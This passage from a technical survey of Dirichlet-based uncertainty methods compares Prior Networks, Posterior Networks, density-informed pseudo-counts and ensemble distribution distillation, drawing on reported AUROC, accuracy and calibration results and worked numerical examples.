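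where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Dirichlets and γ sets the weight of the outliers.

Malinin and Gales's 2018 network detected unfamiliar images well. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its differential entropy separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 90.8% for the entropy of an ordinary softmax network. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet whose photographs look more like CIFAR-10, the figures were 94.6% and 88.7%. Classification error rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.5%. But the network needed an additional cross-entropy loss to classify competitively, and it was hard to train on datasets with many classes.

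### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The difficulty comes from noisy labels. Suppose there are two classes, and inputs of a certain kind belong to each half the time. With β = 100, half of these inputs have the target (101, 1) and the other half have (1, 101). The network can't distinguish them, so it has to give them all the same output. Ideally this would be a narrow Dirichlet centred on (1/2, 1/2).

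The 2018 loss used the forward KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of target density to output density over probability vectors drawn from the target. Averaged over the two labels, this loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two sharp targets to the network's output. The mixture has a peak at each end of the simplex and almost nothing in between. Forward KL heavily penalises an output with little density where the target has a lot, so the network has to cover both peaks. A single Dirichlet can do this only with concentration parameters below 1, and the best fit in this example is about (0.21, 0.21).

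The reverse KL divergence instead averages over probability vectors $p$ drawn from the Dirichlet that the network outputs. Averaging this divergence over the labels averages the logarithms of the target densities, not the densities. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on $p$, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is $\sum_k (\alpha_k - 1) \ln p_k$, which is linear in the concentration parameters. Averaging two such logarithms therefore gives the same form with averaged parameters, so the combined target is a single Dirichlet, here with parameters (51, 51). If 90% of the labels were class 1, the parameters would be (91, 11).

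| | Flat outlier target | Forward KL, noisy labels | Reverse KL, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration parameters | (1, 1) | (0.21, 0.21) | (51, 51) |
| Total concentration S | 2 | 0.42 | 102 |
| Standard deviation of each probability | 0.289 | 0.419 | 0.049 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.193 | 0.457 | 0.005 |

With forward KL, a familiar input with noisy labels looks more unfamiliar than an outlier. Malinin and Gales observed this on artificial data with three overlapping classes and a thin shell of outliers around them. The forward-KL network had higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the data. The reverse-KL network had low mutual information throughout the familiar region and high mutual information outside it. Forward KL is still a sensible choice when the training data include samples from the correct distribution for each input, as when a network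 learns from an ensemble.

Shen and colleagues proved that, on familiar inputs, the reverse-KL loss is equivalent to belief matching with λ = 1/β, so (101, 1, 1) is the ideal output for both. The reverse-KL loss differs from belief matching mainly in its added term for outlier examples.

Switching from forward to reverse KL largely solved the accuracy problem. On CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales measured an error rate of 14.7% with forward KL and 7.5% with reverse KL, without an additional cross-entropy loss. The error rate was 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100, it was 28.1% with reverse KL, 30.4% for the ordinary network and 26.9% for the ensemble. They give no forward-KL result for CIFAR-100.

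They also evaluated out-of-distribution detection using mutual information. They used CIFAR-100 images as training outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks and Tiny-ImageNet images for the CIFAR-100 networks. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar test images | Ensemble of five (AUROC, %) | Forward KL (%) | Reverse KL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
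| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

In the last row, the network had learned to lower its evidence on Tiny-ImageNet images, but this barely helped it separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales attribute the failure to the choice of outliers and to the classifier not having learned the 100 familiar classes well. The ensemble's members trained without outliers, so part of the Prior Networks' advantage in the other rows comes from an extra dataset.

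### Concentration parameters below 1

Reverse KL separates noisy familiar inputs from outliers only when β is large compared with the number of classes. With 100 classes and β = 100, an input that is equally likely to belong to any class has an averaged target of 2 for every class. The mutual information is 0.23 nats for this target and 0.42 nats for the flat outlier target. In the two-class example, the values were 0.005 and 0.193.

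Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, therefore argue against flat targets for outliers. They also found that Prior Networks tend to output a lower S on familiar images that they misclassify, which brings these images still closer to the outliers. They instead give outliers concentration parameters close to 0, so that the density lies in the corners of the simplex. Forward KL produces this kind of output by accident for noisy familiar inputs, but here the network learns to reserve it for outliers.

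Changing the outlier target in the reverse-KL loss doesn't achieve this reliably. With a target below 1 for every class, part of the loss pushes the individual parameters down while another part pushes their sum up, and the values can get out of control. Nandy and colleagues instead use ordinary cross-entropy to train the mean and a separate term to train the width. The term is the average over the classes of

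$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

Training raises this average on familiar inputs and lowers it on outliers. The sigmoid is almost flat for logits above about 5 or below about −5, so it has almost no effect on them there and the cross-entropy dominates. With $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, a logit of 5 gives a concentration parameter of 148 and a logit of −5 gives 0.0067. Replacing the sigmoid with S failed because S has no upper limit, and the training loss stopped being a valid number.

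Nandy and colleagues report consistently better out-of-distribution detection than earlier Prior Networks, but users have to choose the uncertainty score with care. For three classes with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.0067 each, the mutual information is 1.08 nats, about four times that of the flat Dirichlet. The differential entropy is about −284, which would normally indicate extreme certainty. Vacuity would be 148, which is meaningless as a share of belief.

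### Evidence from a density

Any method that trains on outliers depends on which outliers the researcher picks. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (*Posterior Network*, 2020) argue that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. They trained reverse-KL Prior Networks on MNIST with different outliers and measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. With images of clothing as outliers, the network detected other images of clothing perfectly but scored only 78.1% on handwritten Japanese characters. With random noise as outliers, it scored 72.2% on clothing and 53.8% on the characters. Their Posterior Network, which uses no outliers, scored 97.2% and 94.6% on the same two tests.

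A Posterior Network derives its evidence from how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of an input. An encoder network f first turns the input x into a short vector of features, z. Then a normalising flow for each class gives the density of that class's training examples at z. A normalising flow starts from a simple density, such as a Gaussian, and reshapes it with an invertible function. The stretching at each point is easy to calculate, so the reshaped density still integrates to exactly 1. Multiplying the density for class c by $N_c$, the number of training examples in the class, gives the evidence:

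$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, P(z \mid c), \qquad z = f(x)$$

Suppose two classes have 5,000 training examples each. At a point where their densities are 0.02 and 0.0002, the evidence is 100 and 1, and the concentration parameters are (101, 2). At a point between the classes where both densities are 0.01, the parameters are (51, 51). At a remote point where both densities are 0.000002, the parameters are (1.01, 1.01), which give an almost flat Dirichlet distribution.

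The evidence should fall with distance from the training data because the total evidence for each class is fixed. The density integrates to 1, so the evidence for class c, integrated over the whole feature space, is always $N_c$. Raising the density around the training examples must lower it elsewhere. A network that outputs its concentration parameters directly does not have this constraint.

However, unlike an ordinary count, the result depends on the scale of the features, because a density is an amount per unit of volume. If the encoder produced the same six features at half the size, every density would be 64 times as high, even though the training images had not changed. Charpentier and colleagues keep the scale steady by applying batch normalisation to the features, which they found made training more stable.

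Training fits the encoder and the flows together by minimizing the expected cross-entropy, with a small reward for wide Dirichlets. The flows add only about 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in all of VGG16, a standard image classifier.

Charpentier and colleagues tested how much the flows contribute on Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example and 11 classes, two of which they left out of training and used as unfamiliar data. The Posterior Network's S detected the missing classes with a score of 88.7%, compared with 50.6% for an ensemble's disagreement. Without the flows, the Posterior Network's score dropped to 31.2% and its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 55.4%. Adding the flows to an already trained encoder gave 71.8%, so training both together worked better in this case.

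On CIFAR-10 the results are less clear. With VGG16, S separated the test images from house numbers with a score of 77.7%, far above the 49.4% of a Prior Network trained with only noise as outliers. But the largest class probability detected house numbers better than S with all four encoders that Charpentier and colleagues tried, even though S is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs. S scored between 57.7% and 77.7%, and the class probability between 72.2% and 80.2%. The class probability also reflects the density, because the prediction becomes uniform as the evidence approaches 0.

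### A single density and a guarantee at infinity

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replace the separate flows with a single one and let a linear layer predict the class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n(x)\,\chi_k(x), \qquad n(x) = N_H\, P(z)$$

Here $\chi(x)$ is an ordinary vector of class probabilities, $P(z)$ is the density of all training examples together, and $N_H$ is the total budget. The prediction and the amount of evidence now have separate sources, and the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes. Charpentier and colleagues make the budget depend on the number of features, because this helped the density cover larger volumes in higher dimensions. Since the budget isn't simply the number of training examples, the evidence is harder to read as a count of examples.

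They prove that the evidence approaches 0 far from the data. A ReLU encoder eventually responds linearly as almost any input is scaled up, so the features move away in a straight line. A density with bounded derivatives must approach 0 along such a line, which returns the output to the flat Dirichlet. The theorem also assumes that the encoder's linear response isn't degenerate.

The Posterior Network's results on badly scaled images are consistent with the theorem. When Charpentier and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks images of house numbers with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, detection using S scored at least 99.3% for every encoder. Reverse-KL Prior Networks reached at most 24.8%. But the theorem does not limit the evidence for a correctly scaled photograph of an unknown object, because its pixel values lie in the same range as those of the training images.

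### Results from an independent comparison

Shen and colleagues retested both techniques with a shared set of encoders, and their results differ sharply from some of the original ones. The table gives AUROC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The Prior Network used reverse KL with CIFAR-100 images as outliers.

| Network | Score | House numbers (%) | Clothing (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (%) |
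|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Mutual information | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Prior Network | Differential entropy | 77.6 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 81.3 |
| Posterior Network | Mutual information | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Posterior Network | Differential entropy | 95.5 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | Mutual information | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Natural Posterior Network | Differential entropy | 67.0 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 69.7 |

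Malinin and Gales had measured 98.2% on house numbers, compared with 72.6%, using the same familiar data, outlier examples and score. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, belief matching reached 97.5% without outlier examples or a density model, so neither technique brought a visible benefit there.

They traced the Prior Network's poor results to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. Removing these layers improved detection in their tests with VGG-16 and ResNet encoders. One possible reason is that outliers change the batch statistics during training, though the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. Large image classifiers usually contain these layers, which makes training on outliers harder in practice.

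The Natural Posterior Network's mutual information scored far below 50%. Because mutual information depends mainly on S, this score suggests that unfamiliar images usually received more evidence than familiar ones. The result conflicts with the highly competitive detection results that Charpentier and colleagues report for their own version.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of features, but their experiment points to a different problem. They trained a Posterior Network with only two features so that they could plot the feature space. The density model worked as intended, with low uncertainty around the familiar features and high uncertainty elsewhere. The encoder, however, placed the unfamiliar images in the same region as the familiar ones, which is known as feature collapse. No density model can separate two images once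 the encoder has given them the same features. An encoder trained only to tell cats from dogs can discard whatever distinguishes both from a house number. Charpentier and colleagues' 2020 experiments provide better evidence of a problem with dimension, because too many features reduced the Posterior Network's performance.

### Training the classifier and the density separately

Later methods try to avoid these problems by letting the classifier learn its features without the density model. Density-aware evidential learning, which Yoon and Kim proposed in 2024, combines an evidential network's output with the density of the test input's features when it makes a prediction. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, go further and train the two parts independently:

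$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\, \hat P(x)\, \hat P(k \mid x)$$

Here n is the number of training examples, $\hat P(x)$ is an estimate of the input density and $\hat P(k \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class k. The formula comes from counting the training examples in a small region around x. Their number should be proportional to $n P(x)$, and a share $P(k \mid x)$ of them should belong to class k. By Bayes' rule, $n P(x) P(k \mid x)$ equals the Posterior Network's product of class size and class density, but it needs only one density estimate. The classifier can be of any type, including one that doesn't learn by gradient descent, such as a random forest.

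For MNIST, Carlotti and colleagues estimated the density of the raw pixels with a normalising flow. For CIFAR-10, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the 640 features of a large classifier. They also tested the method on spectra from the LAMOST telescope, with galaxies and quasars as the familiar classes and stars as the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows averages over four runs, with AUROC as the measure of detection.

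| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 images (%) | House numbers (%) | LAMOST accuracy (%) | Stars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 81.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 53.2 |
| Density-aware evidential learning | 88.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 77.1 | 57.5 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0 | 90.0 | 96.6 | 89.3 | 67.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 89.3 | 74.3 |

On MNIST, all four methods detected Japanese characters with an AUROC of at least 96.0%, and density-informed pseudo-counts scored highest, at 99.97%. On CIFAR-10, the pseudo-counts matched the ensemble's detection almost exactly with a single pass. The two older density methods used classifiers that were 6 to 13 points less accurate, so better features may explain part of the improvement. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the Posterior Network's weaker results to its use of learned features instead of the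 input itself. But their own CIFAR-10 and LAMOST models also use learned features, so the separate training and the stronger classifier are likelier explanations.

Removing one component at a time showed that detection depended entirely on the density. On CIFAR-10, the density without the classifier separated house numbers with an AUROC of 96.9%, the same as the full method. Without the density, the AUROC was 50.1%. Removing the number of training examples from the method did not affect detection or accuracy, but it made the predictions on familiar images far too cautious.

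The Dirichlet formula helps by making the predicted probabilities themselves depend on the density. Carlotti and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, here the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform prediction. With ten classes, it is 0 for a uniform prediction and 0.9 for complete certainty. On house numbers, the average was 0.11 for density-informed pseudo-counts and 0.42 for the ensemble. The ensemble's predictions on these images were therefore much more confident, even though its uncertainty score ranked them equally well.

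The stellar spectra were harder because stars share many spectral features with galaxies and quasars, and because the small training set limited the quality of the density estimate. The ensemble was clearly better at detecting stars, although both methods classified the familiar spectra equally well.

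## Training a Dirichlet network to copy an ensemble

In belief matching and Prior Networks, the researcher chooses the width of the target Dirichlet through λ or β. An ensemble lets the researcher measure the width instead, from how much separately trained networks disagree about the same input. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) proposes training one Dirichlet network to reproduce that disagreement. Each prediction then needs only one pass, but the method saves no computation in training because the ensemble has to be trained first.

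### From stored predictions to a loss

Distillation means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another model, the teacher. Ordinary ensemble distillation uses only the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$ as the target and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the student's prediction. The student can come close to the ensemble's accuracy, but its target doesn't record whether the members agreed, because the average can be the same either way.

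Ensemble distribution distillation keeps the members' predictions separate. Malinin and colleagues run all M members on every training input and store the resulting probability vectors $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$. They then train a student with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ to make the stored vectors as likely as possible under its Dirichlet. For one input the loss is

$$L = -\ln\Gamma(S) + \sum_k \ln\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_k^{(m)}$$

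Class labels don't appear in this loss, so the student can also learn from unlabelled inputs. Setting the derivatives to zero shows what it is trying to match:

$$\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_k^{(m)} \quad \text{for every class } k$$

The left side is the average of $\ln p_k$ under the Dirichlet. The student therefore matches the ensemble's average log-probabilities, not its average probabilities.

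When the members roughly agree, a Dirichlet can closely match both their average and their disagreement. Suppose three members output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The best-fitting Dirichlet has concentration parameters of about (34.1, 15.3, 7.6), which sum to S = 57. Its mean is (0.598, 0.269, 0.134), compared with the ensemble's average of (0.600, 0.267, 0.133). Its mutual information is 0.017 nats, compared with a disagreement of 0.018 nats in the ensemble. An ordinary student learns only the mean, so the Dirichlet student learns one extra number per input, S.

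A member's probability can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which has no finite logarithm. Malinin and colleagues avoid this by mixing each stored prediction with a uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 0.0001.

### Gaps in the uncertainty far from the data

Malinin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial points in a plane that form three spiral arms, one per class. The arms become noisier towards the outside. They trained an ensemble of 100 networks from different random starting weights on 1,000 points per class. A single network had an average error rate of 13.21%, the ensemble 12.37%, an ordinary student 12.39% and the Dirichlet student 12.47%.

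The Dirichlet student also reproduced the ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty, which is high where the spiral arms overlap. But its epistemic uncertainty was low in some regions far from the spirals, where it had seen no data. The loss constrains the student only at the inputs used for distillation, so the student can extrapolate badly, as an evidential network trained on labels can.

To fill the holes, Malinin and colleagues added a thick ring of points around the spirals and the ensemble's predictions for them. Epistemic uncertainty was then high throughout the outer region, and the error rate barely changed, at 12.50%. They note that the training points alone also provide little disagreement, because the members have all fitted them. An ensemble typically disagrees less on its training data than on new data from the same source.

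The student copies whatever the ensemble predicts on these extra points, so they don't need the flat target that a Prior Network's outliers need, and nobody has to decide whether they are familiar. The points only help if the ensemble's members disagree on them.

### Results on photographs

Malinin and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks on photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The students were also VGG-16 networks. Some students were trained on extra images as well, from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 students and from CIFAR-10 for the others. Training the Dirichlet students only worked with temperature annealing, which starts with softened outputs for both teacher and student. The table gives percentages averaged over three students or single networks.

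| Dataset and measure | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary student | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student + extra images | Prior Network + extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, error | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100, calibration error | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 37.9 |
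| Tiny-ImageNet, error | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, calibration error | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 39.1 |

The Dirichlet student made fewer errors than a single network on all three datasets, but more than the ensemble. Its calibration error was lower than the ordinary student's on all three. It did less well on the negative log-likelihood of the test labels. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.25 for the Dirichlet student, the same as for a single network, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary student and 0.19 for the ensemble.

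The results for out-of-distribution detection are below. Single networks and ordinary students have no separate epistemic score, so their columns use the entropy of the prediction. The ensemble's column uses disagreement, and the other columns use mutual information.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Single network (AUROC, %) | Ordinary student (%) | Ensemble (%) | Dirichlet student (%) | Dirichlet student + extra images (%) |
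|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.9 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 70.5 | 68.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LSUN | 67.5 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

The Dirichlet student's benefit is clearest on CIFAR-100, where it closed almost two thirds of the gap between a single network and the ensemble at detecting LSUN images. Extra images raised this to about 85%. The ordinary student did worse than a single network on this test, so the benefit comes from copying the ensemble's disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the Dirichlet student without extra images was no better than a single network at detecting Tiny-ImageNet. Epistemic scores help less on CIFAR-10 because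 its classes overlap little, so almost any uncertainty signals an unfamiliar image. The ensemble's total uncertainty detected LSUN images as well as its disagreement did on CIFAR-10, but total uncertainty scored only 82.4% on CIFAR-100.

Malinin and colleagues also trained reverse-KL Prior Networks on the same familiar and extra images. On CIFAR-10 these beat the ensemble, detecting both LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet with an AUROC of 95.8%. On CIFAR-100 their mutual information detected Tiny-ImageNet with only 72.7%, and the Tiny-ImageNet networks detected LSUN with 59.5%. But Malinin and colleagues point out that using CIFAR-10 as the extra data put the Prior Networks at a disadvantage on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A Prior Network has to give every extra image a flat target, and they suggest that this made it very underconfident on the familiar images too. The one exception was the Tiny-ImageNet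 network, which detected CIFAR-100 with 100%, probably because CIFAR-100 images look so much like the CIFAR-10 outliers in its training data. The experiment therefore shows that distillation is less sensitive to the choice of extra data, but not that it beats a Prior Network with well-chosen outliers.

A hundred networks are far more than most people would train. Malinin and colleagues varied the ensemble's size and found that students trained to copy 20 networks did better than those trained to copy 5, but found no conclusive gain beyond 20.

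### Why the Dirichlet spreads too far

On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the Dirichlet student's uncertainty scores were distributed much like the ensemble's. On unfamiliar images, the student's scores were consistently higher, and training on extra images raised its total and aleatoric scores further. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the Dirichlet. Once its mean is fixed, only S controls its spread, whereas an ensemble's predictions may form separate clusters or a crescent.

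The effect can be large. Suppose that half of an ensemble's members give an image a probability of 0.991 for "cat", the other half give it 0.991 for "dog", and each member gives 0.001 to each of the nine other classes. All members therefore put almost no probability on the eight classes other than cat and dog. The best-fitting Dirichlet has concentration parameters of 0.342 for cat and dog and 0.162 for each of the others, which sum to S = 1.98.

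| | Ensemble | Best-fitting Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of cat | 0.496 | 0.172 |
| Mean probability of dog | 0.496 | 0.172 |
| Mean probability of the other eight classes together | 0.008 | 0.655 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Aleatoric part (nats) | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Epistemic part (nats) | 0.68 | 1.07 |

The fitted Dirichlet assigns about two thirds of the probability to classes that every member rules out. It has to be very wide to cover both 0.991 and 0.001 for cat, and a Dirichlet that is wide for two classes is wide for all ten. It can still match the average log-probability of a class such as "truck" because occasional draws give truck a vanishingly small probability. These draws pull the average logarithm down, even though truck's probability is above 0.001 in more than half of draws.

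The loss does little to prevent this. Maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, so the student has to cover every cluster of the ensemble's predictions, just as the 2018 Prior Network had to cover both peaks when labels were noisy. The loss penalises the student much less for putting density where no member's prediction lies.

The over-spreading doesn't necessarily harm out-of-distribution detection. If the ensemble members disagree mostly on unfamiliar images, exaggerating their disagreement preserves or even improves the ranking of images by uncertainty. However, it also makes the student's predictions underconfident, which helps explain why its negative log-likelihood was worse than the ordinary student's.

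In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) accept that a Dirichlet may model an ensemble poorly. They argue that a student needs to learn only the mean of the ensemble's predictions and their overall disagreement, not how those predictions cluster or skew. For tasks with many classes, they replace the stored predictions with a proxy target, a single Dirichlet built from those two quantities.

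### Replacing the Dirichlet

Other researchers have changed the distribution that the student outputs. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, fit a normal distribution to the members' logits. With ten classes, their student outputs nine means and nine variances, using the tenth class as a reference. Its output can therefore be uncertain about cat and dog but certain that the image doesn't show a truck. A single normal distribution still can't represent two separate clusters. Calculating the uncertainty scores also requires random samples, but drawing them takes little compute because it doesn't need another pass through the network.

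They distilled ensembles of ten networks and tested the students on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and changed contrast. The student with a normal distribution had calibration comparable to the ensemble's but slightly lower accuracy. They drew the same conclusion about a Dirichlet student trained for comparison, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one distribution over the other.

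Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, go further and model each member as a random function:

$$f(x) = \mu(x) + L\,Z\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is a member's vector of logits, and the student network outputs the mean logits $\mu(x)$ and a short vector of features $\Phi(x)$. $L$ is a learned matrix, and $Z$ is a matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Using the same draw of $Z$ for every input simulates one complete ensemble member. A Dirichlet student describes the spread at each input separately, so it doesn't capture which predictions at different inputs belong to the same member.

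The experiments compared the latent factor model with a Dirichlet student trained on the proxy target and with a method from *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2025). Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into samples from a desired distribution, here the ensemble's predictions. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 calibration error (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) |
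|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 94.2 | 0.9 | 81.4 | 1.4 |
| Dirichlet student with proxy target | 90.9 | 2.1 | 67.6 | 7.4 |
| Flow-matching student | 90.6 | 2.8 | 64.2 | 11.4 |
| Latent factor model | 93.4 | 2.8 | 79.7 | 9.5 |

The latent factor model was 12 points more accurate than the Dirichlet student on CIFAR-100 and had a better negative log-likelihood, 0.90 compared with 1.24. The paper describes the model's advantage as consistent and highlights calibration error, but the Dirichlet student had lower calibration error on both datasets. The student's poor accuracy also contrasts with the 2019 results, in which the Dirichlet student outperformed a single network on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes the gap to unstable learning of the Dirichlet parameters, so better training might narrow it. None of these measurements tests whether a student reproduces the ensemble's epistemic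 uncertainty on unfamiliar images.

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues do test this in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). For each class, their student learns to output the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives, rather than a density. These intervals define a credal set, the set of all probability vectors that fit within them. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

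In the cat-and-dog example, the intervals for cat and dog run from 0.001 to 0.991, while the other classes stay at exactly 0.001. The epistemic score is 0.68 nats, the same as the ensemble's disagreement. But the intervals don't reflect how many members chose each class. If 99 members chose cat and one chose dog, the credal set would be identical, although the ensemble's disagreement would be much smaller.

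Wang and colleagues distilled ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ran each method 15 times. They trained the VGG-16 networks from scratch and started the ResNet-50 networks from pretrained weights. The detection columns show AUROC for the epistemic score.

| Network | Method | Accuracy (%) | House numbers (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ensemble | 93.5 | 90.0 | 93.2 |
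| VGG-16 | Dirichlet student | 91.1 | 90.9 | 93.8 |
| VGG-16 | Credal student | 92.2 | 93.6 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Ensemble | 93.4 | 89.5 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Dirichlet student | 80.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Credal student | 91.8 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

With VGG-16, the credal student's lead over the Dirichlet student was only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs. With ResNet-50, the lead was much larger, but the Dirichlet student had not learned the classification task properly, and its accuracy varied by about six points between runs. These Dirichlet students used the 2019 training recipe, including temperature annealing. With the credal student's simpler settings, their accuracy fell to 74.6% for VGG-16 and 61.2% for ResNet-50. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the credal student is easier to train, but weaker evidence that intervals represent disagreement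 better than a well-trained Dirichlet would.

The credal student also detected unfamiliar images better than its teacher ensemble. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty differently for the two, using mutual information for the ensemble and the range of entropies for the student. When they used total uncertainty instead, the ResNet-50 ensemble reached 94.9% on house numbers and the credal student 94.8%. They have not yet scaled the method to 100 or 1,000 classes, where most probabilities are close to zero and could destabilise the part of the loss that fits the intervals.

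### Changing the source of disagreement

A student network's uncertainty estimates can only be as informative as the disagreement it learns to copy. Shen and colleagues regard distillation as the best use of evidential networks because it makes their epistemic uncertainty a well-defined measure of how much predictions vary when a random training procedure is repeated on the available data. What this uncertainty means depends on which parts of the procedure are random. In a deep ensemble, these are the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Another method takes its teacher predictions from a single network using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units.

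Shen and colleagues propose bootstrap distillation, which varies the training data. They draw M random subsets of the training set, without replacement, and train one network on each. A Dirichlet student then learns from the M sets of predictions with the same likelihood loss as before. If a prediction changes a lot between subsets, the data don't determine it well, which is close to what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean. The method was among the best in their own comparison, but it requires training M networks as well as the student.

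For language models, *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* replaces the separately trained networks with two teachers that need less compute, both based on Mistral 7B. One classifies each text with several prompts and gives each prompt a learned weight. The other, Laplace LoRA, estimates how uncertain the fine-tuned weights are and draws 10,000 samples of them. The student learns from the same Dirichlet likelihood, with the prompt weights in place of the plain average. It computes evidence with a softplus and adds 1 to get the Dirichlet parameters.

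The Dirichlet student took 11 to 36 times less computing time than the prompt ensemble on four text classification tasks. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary softmax student's on every task. Calibration varied more. On Yahoo questions, the Dirichlet student had the lowest calibration error, at 4.2%, compared with 12.3% for the softmax student and 19.4% for the prompt ensemble. On YouTube comments, it had the highest, at 9.7%, compared with 1.5% for the softmax student and 3.1% for the ensemble.

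In the out-of-distribution tests, the familiar data were Amazon product reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative.

| Unfamiliar texts | Prompt ensemble, epistemic score (AUROC, %) | Dirichlet student, epistemic score (%) | Prompt ensemble, total uncertainty (%) | Softmax student, total uncertainty (%) | Dirichlet student, total uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 47 | 82 | 40 | 45 | 82 |
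| YouTube comments | 89 | 90 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| Yahoo questions | 92 | 95 | 90 | 83 | 100 |

The Dirichlet student detected unfamiliar texts better than the ensemble did, especially film reviews. It can't have learned this from the ensemble, which did no better than chance on film reviews. The paper attributes the improvement to side effects of early stopping and of the Dirichlet output. The Yahoo result is also hard to interpret, because the Yahoo task has ten classes and the Amazon task has two. Entropy can reach 2.30 nats on Yahoo questions but only 0.69 on Amazon reviews, so a nearly uniform prediction is enough to identify a Yahoo question.

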